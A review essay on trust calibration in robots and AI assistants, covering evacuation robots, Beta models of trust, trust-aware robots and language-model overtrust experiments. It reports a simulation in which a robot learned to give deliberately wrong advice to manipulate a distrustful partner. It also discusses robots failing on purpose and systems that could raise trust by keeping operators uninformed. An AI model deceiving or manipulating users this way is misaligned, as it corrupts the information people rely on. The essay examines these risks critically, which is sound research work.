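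Forgetting may also play a part, because participants answered a question about the robot and read about the emergency between the times when the early and late messages were given. In a later test, Wagner found trust rates of 23% for an early message and 70% for a late one. When only a small survey separated the two times, the rates were 33% and 58%, a smaller gap.

The late messages probably look more effective than they were. The researchers excluded the 29% of participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. Someone who ran straight for the exit sign may never have read a message that appeared during the emergency, so this rule would tend to remove people who had ignored the robot. It would not have the same effect on the early groups, who saw their message before they had to choose an exit.

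*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated evacuation in which a robot directed people away from the route a crowd was taking. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured how much trust a robot's apology restores. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot delivered bricks in one task and counted them in the other. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the gain was in their ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, which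 an apology gives some evidence of. Because an apology shows very little about whether a robot can do its task, it makes sense that their ratings of its competence recovered only partly.

### Predictable and varied failures

Operators in the milk plant tolerated a constant fault better than an erratic one. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested whether people also tolerate a robot better when it repeats the same failure than when it fails in a new way. Fifty-four people each solved six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too loosely and carried on without the piece.

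Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw three different failures once each. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 before any failure and 5.69 after the first. After the second, trust rose among people who had seen the same failure again and fell slightly among those who had seen a new one. This pattern was expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The only reliable difference was that people who had seen varied failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second failure. This difference had disappeared by the third.

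According to the abstract, repeating the same failure did less harm to both trust and perceived intelligence, but these tests don't support the claim about trust. With only 18 people in one group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The failures were also mild, and three failures may be too few for people to learn to work around a fault.

How the robot responded to its failures mattered more. Each participant experienced three responses. In one, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. In the third, it named the error, apologised and, if it had misplaced or dropped a piece, corrected the mistake. When the robot misplaced or dropped a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure in either way than if it carried on. When it froze, a failure that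 fixed itself, the response made no reliable difference.

### Does repair improve calibration?

People's trust was not reliably higher when the robot diagnosed and corrected its error than when it only suspected an error and left them to find and fix it. The first robot is clearly more capable, so their trust had poor resolution, unless the experiment was too small to detect a difference. It was reasonable, however, to trust either robot more than the silent one, because users who get a warning know when to check.

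An apology or promise improves the calibration of trust only if reliable robots are more likely to give it than unreliable ones. Suppose 100 robots have each taken a bad detour, and 60 of them have a correct map of the exits while 40 do not. All 100 then display the same promise, and the share of people who follow rises from 24% to 70%. This corrects undertrust in the 60 robots with correct maps, but people also follow the other 40 more often, because the promise doesn't help them tell which robots have a correct map.

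The message "This exit is closer" had the same weakness. The robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one, and participants did not try to check the claim. By contrast, in one of the messages Wagner lists, the robot explains that it had trouble seeing the room and has since fixed its camera. If true, this gives people a reason to expect better guidance, but it will mislead them if designers program it into a robot whose camera still doesn't work.

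Repeated failures limit how much a robot's words can raise trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites a finding by Esterwood and Robert that after three violations, none of the repair strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response. In both cases people gave some weight to the robot's record over its words, which makes their trust better calibrated if the robot really is unreliable.

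Researchers could test calibration directly by having two robots, one repaired and one still faulty, make the same apology, then seeing whether people come to follow the repaired one more. They could also measure whether a message lowers trust when it should. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. In the puzzle experiment, people trusted the robot more when it admitted a possible error than when it said nothing. An evacuation robot may therefore need to explicitly point people to the exit signs as well as admit that it is lost.

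## Drones that detect threats: trust as a running estimate of reliability

In the evacuation experiments, the robot had guided most participants only once when they decided whether to follow it. Someone who uses a system every day sees hundreds of successes and failures, and each may change her trust a little. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) proposed that her trust then behaves like a running estimate of how often the system succeeds. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows how trust can settle at the wrong level even when a person considers everything she sees.

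### The surveillance task

The data came from an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues. Each of 39 participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' camera images. The two tasks had separate displays, and participants could see only one at a time. The drones reported whether they had detected a threat, so a participant who trusted the reports could spend more time steering.

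The drones were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and their errors included both false alarms and misses. After practising, participants completed 100 trials and rated their trust after each one.

### How the model works

The model describes a user's trust with two numbers, α and β, which are roughly the amounts of favourable and unfavourable evidence she has about the system. Their starting values represent her attitude before the first trial. Each success adds an amount ws to α, and each failure adds an amount wf to β. Predicted trust is the favourable share of the total:

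Trust = α / (α + β)

α and β define a Beta distribution, a curve that describes uncertainty about a proportion. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as evidence accumulates. A user with α = 8 and β = 4 has the same trust, 0.67, as a user with α = 80 and β = 40, but one more failure will lower the second user's trust much less.

If both weights are 1 and the system's reliability never changes, the formula is a standard statistical estimate of that reliability. Unequal weights represent people who react more strongly to failures than to successes, or the reverse. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to each participant, wf was usually larger than ws.

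As a made-up example, suppose α = 8, β = 4, ws = 1 and wf = 3. Trust starts at 0.67, and a failure on the first trial lowers it to 8/15, or 0.53. If the user sees 50 successes first, α rises to 58 and trust to 0.94. A failure then lowers trust to 58/65, or 0.89. The same failure lowers trust by 0.13 at the beginning but only about 0.04 after 50 successes.

Failures can reduce trust more than successes raise it, even when the two are weighted equally. With both weights at 1 and the same starting point, a success raises trust by 2.6 points and a failure lowers it by 5.1, because the user already expected the system to succeed more often than not. So a large drop after a failure doesn't prove that someone is overreacting. Researchers have to compare it with the drop in an unbiased estimate.

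### How well it predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested the model on one participant at a time, using data from the other 38 to learn how people's trust generally changes. The model received the tested participant's trust ratings from the first 10 trials and then one rating in every 10. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation from the milk plant and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek.

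One likely reason for the difference is that each outcome affects trust less in the Beta model as a person gains experience, whereas in the other two models its effect stays the same. Most participants' ratings fit the Beta model's pattern, varying at first and then settling. But the comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage, because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the drones' performance, and OPTIMo normally also uses the person's behaviour.

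Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes the full version of OPTIMo, which treats trust as a hidden quantity and calculates the probability of each level of trust. Changes in the robot's performance shift these probabilities, and the model then revises them based on what the user does. For example, low trust becomes more probable if she takes over the controls, and an increase in trust becomes more probable if she presses a button to report one. The model has separate settings for each user, including how inclined she is to take over regardless of her level of trust.

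In one of Xu's studies, 21 robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads and coastlines. Their trust ratings were strongly related to how often they took over, but only weakly to how often the drone's software failed. Removing the behavioural data therefore took away some of OPTIMo's best evidence. Guo and Yang's result shows that their model makes good use of a performance record, but not that it would outperform the full version of OPTIMo.

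They also did not compare their model with the simplest method, repeating each person's latest rating until they gave a new one. The model's accuracy depended partly on these ratings. Its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every 2 trials to 0.085 with one every 25.

### Three patterns of learning

Guo and Yang sorted participants by their average trust and by how well the model had predicted their trust over time. Those they called Bayesian decision makers adjusted their trust in line with the drones' performance and gradually settled on a level. Oscillators' trust kept moving up and down. Disbelievers' trust was low throughout, and four participants almost always gave very low ratings.

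The name "Bayesian decision maker" doesn't quite fit, since someone who counts each failure three times is not following Bayes' rule for estimating reliability. The oscillators are a less certain group because the model's errors helped to define them. Some may have followed a consistent rule that the model doesn't include, such as judging the drones by the last few trials. An hour of ratings also cannot show whether a disbeliever distrusts machines in general or only these drones.

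Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, found different patterns. Their 51 participants supervised a formation of robots searching for 30 survivors in a simulated area 50 km across. A wide formation moved faster, but a narrow one detected survivors better. Their trust model compared the recent rate of finding survivors with the average rate so far, and let trust respond differently to good and bad results.

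Trust rose and fell at similar speeds for 59.2% of participants, whom the researchers called ambivalent. Another 32.6% were pessimistic, losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly, and 8.2% (about four people) were optimistic, with the opposite pattern. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, a model of the whole group had smaller worst-case errors than models fitted to individuals. People's reactions changed between the first session and the second, so a model fitted closely to one person's first session could be misleading.

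These labels also need some caution. In the fitted model for the pessimistic group, better-than-usual performance slightly lowers trust. It seems unlikely that a third of people would react that way, so the model may reflect a gradual drift in their ratings that had little to do with performance.

### When trust settles at the wrong level

In the Beta model, trust in a system with constant reliability r eventually approaches

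r × ws / (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

If the weights are equal, this is r. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time tends towards 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. More experience doesn't correct this undertrust, because each new failure also counts three times as much.

| Reliability | Eventual trust with equal weights | Eventual trust if failures count three times as much |
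|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The user who counts each failure three times trusts every system too little (poor calibration, in Lee and See's terms), but she distinguishes between these three systems more sharply than someone who weights successes and failures equally (higher resolution). Her low ratings may also reflect how bad a failure would be for her, rather than a mistaken belief about how often failures happen. A trust rating of 0.75 does not necessarily mean she expects the system to be right 75% of the time. Yang's participants rated both the drones' reliability and their own trust, so researchers can check whether the two differ.

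Equal weights cause a different problem when the system becomes less reliable, because trust falls too slowly. Suppose a user again starts with α = 8 and β = 4, both weights are 1, and she sees 100 successes in a row. Her trust rises to 0.96. The system's reliability then drops to 70%, and she sees 14 successes and 6 failures in the next 20 trials. Her trust is now 122/132, or 0.92, which is still far too high. If reliability stays at 70%, her trust will take about 184 trials from the start of the decline to fall to 0.80.

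The long good record misleads her because the model assumes that reliability stayed the same across all 120 trials. Someone who considered that the system might have changed would notice much sooner, because a system that still failed only about 4% of the time would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing six or more times in 20 trials. Real people may do better or worse than either calculation. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual reality study, found that people notice changes in a robot's reliability differently from what probability theory would predict.

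Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes constant reliability and that the user learns at once whether the system succeeded. The second assumption can fail when a participant stays on the steering display, because they may never learn that the drones missed a threat and may count that trial as a success. The model also weights false alarms and misses equally, although people notice false alarms more easily.

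### Does it matter when failures happen?

If the weights are fixed, the order of successes and failures has no effect on final trust. Suppose the user from the first example sees 19 successes and one failure. If the failure comes first, her trust falls to 0.53 and then climbs to 0.79. If it comes last, her trust climbs to 0.87 and then falls to the same 0.79. Her trust is therefore lower for most of the session with an early failure than with a late one.

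This prediction conflicts with Fox and Boehm-Davis's finding that trust is more resilient after a good start. They studied systems that advise drivers about traffic. In *The Effects of Information Accuracy on User Trust and Compliance*, Fox (1996) had proposed testing Muir's theory of how trust develops by giving people inaccurate reports of congestion.

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) varied when a real robot failed. Participants guided it through a slalom course and could let it steer itself or share control with it. A second task kept them busy enough to need the robot's help. In different runs, the robot became unreliable early, in the middle or late, and participants heard a recorded message reporting each wrong turn.

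In a further analysis, *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues found that participants changed modes more often when the robot became unreliable in the middle of the run. When it became unreliable early, those who switched away from self-steering after a warning took longer to do so and had heard more warnings by then. The analysis covered only a few dozen such switches, but it suggests that newcomers are slow to recognise a failure. It does not show that they lose more trust because of it.

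The same analysis shows that use can be a poor measure of trust. People who had heard more warnings before switching reported lower trust but spent more time letting the robot steer itself. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that these people could not tell the robot's mistakes from their own and so chose the easier way to drive.

Other evidence suggests that late failures damage trust more. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people an image classifier's verdicts on 14 images. Most participants saw one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media, and rated their trust at the end.

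Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the false alarm was serious and came last. When a minor false alarm came last, trust was 3.35. Timing made less difference overall. Trust averaged 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after an error on the last. The effects were clearest in the military scenario, and no comparison was statistically reliable in the social media scenario. Freel and colleagues also cite two earlier robot experiments with conflicting results. Failures at the end did the most harm in one, while severe errors at the beginning did the most harm in the other.

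Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. People who rate a system just after its only error have had no chance to see it recover. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, point out that a questionnaire after a run doesn't show how trust changed during the run and may give too much weight to the first or last events. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure trust throughout runs that have the same failures at different times and a long period of good performance after the last failure.

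The evidence doesn't establish whether early or late failures matter more in general. But either result contradicts the fixed-weight model, in which order has no effect on final trust, so that model can only be an approximation.

### Models in which memories fade

A simple way to make order matter is to let old evidence fade. Suppose α and β each shrink by 5% before every trial, and the weights are both 1. After the 100 successes and the 20 trials at 70% reliability, with the failures spread evenly, trust would be about 0.81 instead of 0.92. The disadvantage is that trust never fully settles. Even if reliability stayed at 90%, trust would typically vary by about 0.05 with chance runs of successes and failures. A person with a short memory would notice changes in reliability sooner, but could look like one of Guo and Yang's oscillators.

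*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) explains trust with a general theory of memory. In the model, a person stores each experience as a combination of the situation, her choice and the outcome. When she chooses again, she recalls past experiences and blends their outcomes into an expectation, with more weight on experiences that are recent, frequent or similar to the present situation.

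The influence of recency comes from an equation for how easily a person recalls a memory:

Activation = log(Σ t^(−d)) + noise

Here t is the time since each occurrence of the experience, d is how fast memory fades, and Σ means summing over all occurrences. If d is 0.5, an occurrence 100 trials ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as one on the previous trial. Old successes always count a little, but a few recent failures can outweigh many of them.

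The researchers compared the model with people searching aerial images for a red circle. On each trial, participants could ask for help from an automated assistant, which responded at once but was right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The model matched people's choices well, and its estimate of the assistant's reliability was similar to people's own ratings.

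Unlike the Beta model, this model can represent trust that depends on the situation. A user who remembers that the assistant failed with old data and succeeded with fresh data may trust it only when its data are fresh. But the tendency to favour recent experiences doesn't explain why trust might be more fragile after a bad start. The loop between trust and use could explain this if a bad start makes people stop using the assistant early.

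### Systems that respond to estimated trust

A machine that can estimate its user's trust can change its behaviour in response. Xu built robots that switch to more cautious control when their estimate of the supervisor's trust drops, and tested them in simulations and on a real vehicle. *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, a Purdue University dissertation, models a person's trust and workload together so that a decision aid can adjust to both while the person works.

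*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) goes further by having the robot plan ahead. The robot clears a table while a person watches and can step in. Its software estimates the person's trust, predicts how each action would change that trust, and chooses the actions that should give the best result for the pair. The researchers tested it with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot.

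The robot began with objects that would do little harm if dropped, which built up trust before it reached for anything fragile. It also sometimes failed on purpose. This can make sense if a person trusts the robot too much, because a harmless failure may persuade her to step in before the robot breaks something. In the study, the robot could improve the pair's performance by raising or lowering trust, but maximizing trust would not necessarily do so.

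*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a more troubling strategy, found in a simulation. A robot scans a series of sites for threats and recommends whether its human partner should put on heavy protective gear before entering. The researchers compared two assumptions about how a person who distrusts the robot responds. She might ignore its advice and use her own judgement, or she might do the opposite of what it recommends.

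Under the second assumption, when trust was low, the robot's best strategy was sometimes to give the wrong advice so that the person would do the right thing. The robot arrived at this strategy because its goal included only the person's health and the time taken, not because anyone programmed it to mislead her. Guo and colleagues reduced this behaviour by adding a reward for gaining trust, which was larger early in the mission, and the pair's performance suffered little.

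### Gaining trust without deserving it

A machine that can estimate trust could learn to raise it without becoming more reliable. This was impossible in the simulation with protective gear, where trust rose only when the robot's recommendation turned out to be right. Real people's trust can rise for other reasons, so the same reward could lead a real robot to do whatever raises trust most easily.

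Freel and colleagues warn that designers could arrange a system's outputs "to end on a high note", which would leave users with a better impression of the same error rate. In a project report published on the research-funding site Grantome, Steinfeld and Yanco's team say that operators trusted a robot more when they were less aware of what was happening around it. Telling operators about the robot's status also raised trust, but gave them more work. A system rewarded for high trust and low workload could therefore do well by keeping its operator uninformed.

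Even starting with easy tasks can mislead people. Suppose a robot succeeds with 95% of plastic bottles but only 60% of wine glasses. A user who starts with α = 8 and β = 4, and sets both weights to 1, watches it try to move 20 bottles and drop one of them. Her trust rises to 0.84. If she applies that figure to the glasses, she will let the robot handle them when she should not. The same order would help if the robot were equally good with both.

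Estimating how much someone trusts a system does not show how much they should trust it. For that, designers need to know how reliable the system is at each task and in each set of conditions, including ones they have not tested. This problem remains even if the aim is to calibrate trust, not to maximise it, as defenders of these systems can argue. The table-clearing robot did sometimes lower trust, and Williams and colleagues hope to guide a supervisor's trust "towards an appropriate equilibrium".

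A designer who knows that the robot drops four glasses in ten could use that knowledge more directly, by having the robot tell the user so instead of dropping a bottle on purpose to make her more careful. Researchers could compare the two methods by measuring whether users step in for the glasses while still leaving the bottles to the robot. This would also show whether estimating the user's trust adds anything to telling the user accurately what the robot can do.

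## Language-model assistants: trusting answers that are hard to check

Assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject using a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Guo and Yang's model of trust assumes that users learn at once whether the system was right, but people who ask an assistant a question often never find out. They usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell a right reply from a wrong one, and checking takes up much of the time the assistant saved.

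### Errors that count as successes

Suppose a user counts every answer as right unless she notices an error. If the assistant's true accuracy is r and she notices a share q of its errors, the accuracy she observes is

Observed accuracy = 1 − q × (1 − r)

Suppose an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly on every subject. In her own field, a user might notice 80% of its errors, so it will seem 84% accurate. In a field she knows nothing about, she might notice only 10% of them, so it will seem 98% accurate. She will therefore learn from experience to trust the assistant most where she is least able to check it. Further use won't correct this, because she will keep missing the same share of errors.

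Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether people's trust becomes better calibrated with experience when nobody tells them which outputs were right. They used an image classifier that looks for skin cancer, rather than a language model. After a short lesson on recognising melanoma, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 of the classifier's predictions without learning the true diagnoses. Their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 predictions.

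The participants had first read one of five introductions to the classifier. One of these showed that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Compared with an introduction that gave no examples, this warning made a reliable difference to the calibration of people's case-by-case judgements in only about half of the analyses. It made no reliable difference to their trust in the system as a whole after adjusting for differences between the groups.

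The set of 15 cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the introductions. It explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their case-by-case trust matched the classifier's performance, while the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants picked up on the quality of the predictions, but the classifier did better on some sets than on others, so even people who trusted every set equally would have matched its performance more closely on some of them. Variation in trust itself is a better guide to what participants noticed, and the sets explained only about 6% of it.

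People notice an error when somebody corrects it in front of them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a semester's courses with a simulated human adviser, who in some groups had an AI assistant. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule. Participants trusted the adviser less if the adviser had at first overlooked an invalid course, but they did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. The adviser would presumably have kept the participants' trust if nobody had caught it.

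### Similar questions, different accuracy

An operator in the milk plant could form a separate opinion of each controller because she could see which one she was using. A language model has no such visible parts, and it may be accurate on one question but very inaccurate on another that looks just like it.

For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model Step 3.5 Flash got nearly all of them wrong. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were often right about the other films, but all three failed on the question about Monica's vehicle.

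A user who tries one of the stronger models on five of these questions could reasonably expect a good answer to the sixth. To predict the failure, she would need to know how much text about each film the model had learned from. She can't see that, and she can adjust her trust only according to differences she can recognise.

### Wrong advice and false confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues used the film questions to test whether people still say "I don't know" when they can ask an AI. Across five experiments, 3,132 people received the six questions and could leave any blank. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash or, in most of the experiments, see answers it had given earlier.

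In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people with it 6%. The later experiments had similar results, even when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. With no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, while people with it got 9.2% right and rated their confidence at 76. In the groups playing for money, confidence was 38 without the AI and 74 with it, which is the difference the abstract describes as "nearly doubled".

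Accuracy fell, so the AI must have led some people to get questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. In the experiments with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and a blank cost nothing. Someone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time, as it might be on ordinary trivia, would expect to gain 6 cents by copying its answer. Copying makes sense given that belief, but the person is mistaken in applying a belief formed on ordinary questions to unusual ones.

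The experiments also don't show what happens when the advice is usually right. In that case, fewer blanks would be an improvement, and higher confidence would be partly justified.

AI advice does not always make people more confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment with 440 people in which AI advice that contradicted their judgement was linked to lower confidence, especially among those who rejected the advice. Many participants in the film experiments probably had no answer of their own for the AI to contradict.

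### What readers infer from an answer

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers call the probability of the chosen option the model's confidence. It contains information about the answer's accuracy that the wording does not convey, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with what readers inferred from the text. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

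One measure of how well such estimates separate right answers from wrong ones is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. With guessing, this would happen half the time. GPT-3.5's own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% of the time, but readers' estimates were higher for it only 59% of the time. The results for the other two models were similar.

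Readers also thought the multiple-choice answers were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half the questions right, so readers used to seeing them do better would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that depends only on how they ranked the answers.

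In a second experiment, 179 people read answers that varied in how certain they sounded ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") and in whether they included a long explanation, a short one or none. The wording strongly affected readers' confidence in the answers. Readers were also more confident in longer answers, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Language models may have learned to write long, persuasive answers because developers train them on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

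Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones. No participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn over weeks to take such wording more seriously or would stop noticing it.

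### Updates that break what users have learned

A user who has learned where her assistant fails may have to relearn this when its maker replaces the model. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with a game in which workers used an AI's advice to decide whether each of 150 objects was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the right answer computed, but earned nothing for doing so.

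Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even. To earn anything, she had to learn a rule such as "Marvin is wrong about blue squares", using the feedback she got after every object.

Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version made mistakes only on objects the old one had also got wrong. For others, it also made mistakes on objects the old version had got right. The first kind of update improved the team's performance, but teams given the second kind did worse than they would have with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate.

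The payments show how this can happen. A worker who knows the original rule accepts the recommendations on 80 of every 100 objects and earns $3.20. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the new version gets all of those blue squares right but fails on 15 other objects. If she keeps using the old rule, she will accept 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earn 20 cents. If the 15 errors were all among the blue squares, she would still earn $3.20 with the old rule, and could earn $3.40 once she learned the new one.

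Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets always gave better predictions overall, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. It improved when they changed what training tries to minimise:

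Total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes training penalise new errors more heavily. Up to a point, raising λ made updates more compatible while reducing accuracy only slightly.

Users of language models are in some ways worse off than the workers in the game. The errors rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", and users often get no feedback that would help them learn a new rule. But an update can only make what people have learned about the old model's errors out of date, so it matters less to someone who never knew where that model failed.

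### When reported trust falls more than reliance

A user who notices errors may say she trusts the assistant less but still follow its advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance does not consistently fall to match. This conclusion rests mainly on an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, the only one of the six studies that deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that experiment, reliance fell less than trust ratings did.

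It is hard to say how much reliance should fall when trust falls, since people report trust on a rating scale and show reliance in their decisions. A user may reasonably trust an assistant less and still follow it if she has no better alternative, as with the robot guide that took a detour. To show that she relies on it too much, researchers would need to know how well she would do without it.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to track human trust and machine performance together. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while a hidden researcher sometimes introduced faults into its replies. After each of 144 steps, the software compared a score for the person's trust with a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness. In 16 of the 25 cases where a fault lowered the chatbot's score, the person's trust score did not change.

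Those participants may have missed the faults, or noticed them and thought them unimportant. The trust score also depended mostly on whether the person accepted the reply, and their ratings made up only about 15% of it, so it could hardly show a fall in trust if people kept accepting replies. Observers set the machine's score by judging how serious each fault was.

The machine's score began at 0.925, the model's result on a general-knowledge test, while participants' initial trust averaged 0.66. The software therefore classified all 15 people as undertrusting before anyone had asked a question. But a general-knowledge test is weak evidence of how well a chatbot will assess a legal dispute, and 0.66 may have been the more accurate score.

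### Better judgement or less acceptance

A good remedy for overtrust leads people to accept fewer wrong answers while they go on accepting right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its maker tries either a general warning or a cue that tends to appear beside the wrong answers:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in acceptance rates |
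|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 points |
| General warning | 60 of 80 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 points |
| Informative cue | 76 of 80 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 55 points |

Both remedies reduce the number of wrong answers people accept, but the warning makes people more suspicious without helping them tell which answers are wrong. It prevents 4 errors but also stops people from accepting 16 right answers, which they must then check or replace with their own guesses.

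When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people before each question that money was at stake, people with access to the AI consulted it for 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. Nearly all the AI's advice was wrong, so any loss of trust in it could have had this effect. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reminder helped people tell good advice from bad or only made them trust the AI less. With a mostly accurate assistant, the same caution might have lowered their scores.

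A general warning may not make people more cautious. Ding and colleagues' chatbot displayed "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes" when the software classified a user as overtrusting. This warning appeared without any other intervention 26 times, and in 21 of those cases the user's trust score did not change.

### Explanations and stated probabilities

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave participants AI advice on ten visual puzzles in one experiment and ten logic questions in another. The puzzles required finding the missing panel of a pattern, and the logic questions came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each experiment. Each group of 20 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with one kind of further information.

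| Task and support | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, stated probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

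On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as people who read an explanation, roughly 30 out of 80 compared with 13. But the four forms of support did not differ statistically significantly in how often people corrected errors (p = 0.055), how often they followed right answers, or how accurate they were overall. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot.

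To correct an error, participants had to doubt the AI's answer and then find the right one. People working without AI solved only about 25% of the puzzles, so someone who rightly distrusted the AI would often have replaced one wrong answer with another. The probabilities may have helped here too, because they covered every option, so a participant who doubted the first choice could pick the option rated next most likely.

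On the LSAT questions, the model's own explanations helped people most. Those who read the explanations followed more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than people who saw only the answer, a sign of better judgement. The gain in accuracy was large and statistically reliable. Perhaps readers could check each step of a verbal argument against the question, whereas an explanation of a visual pattern is harder to follow. Even so, they left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

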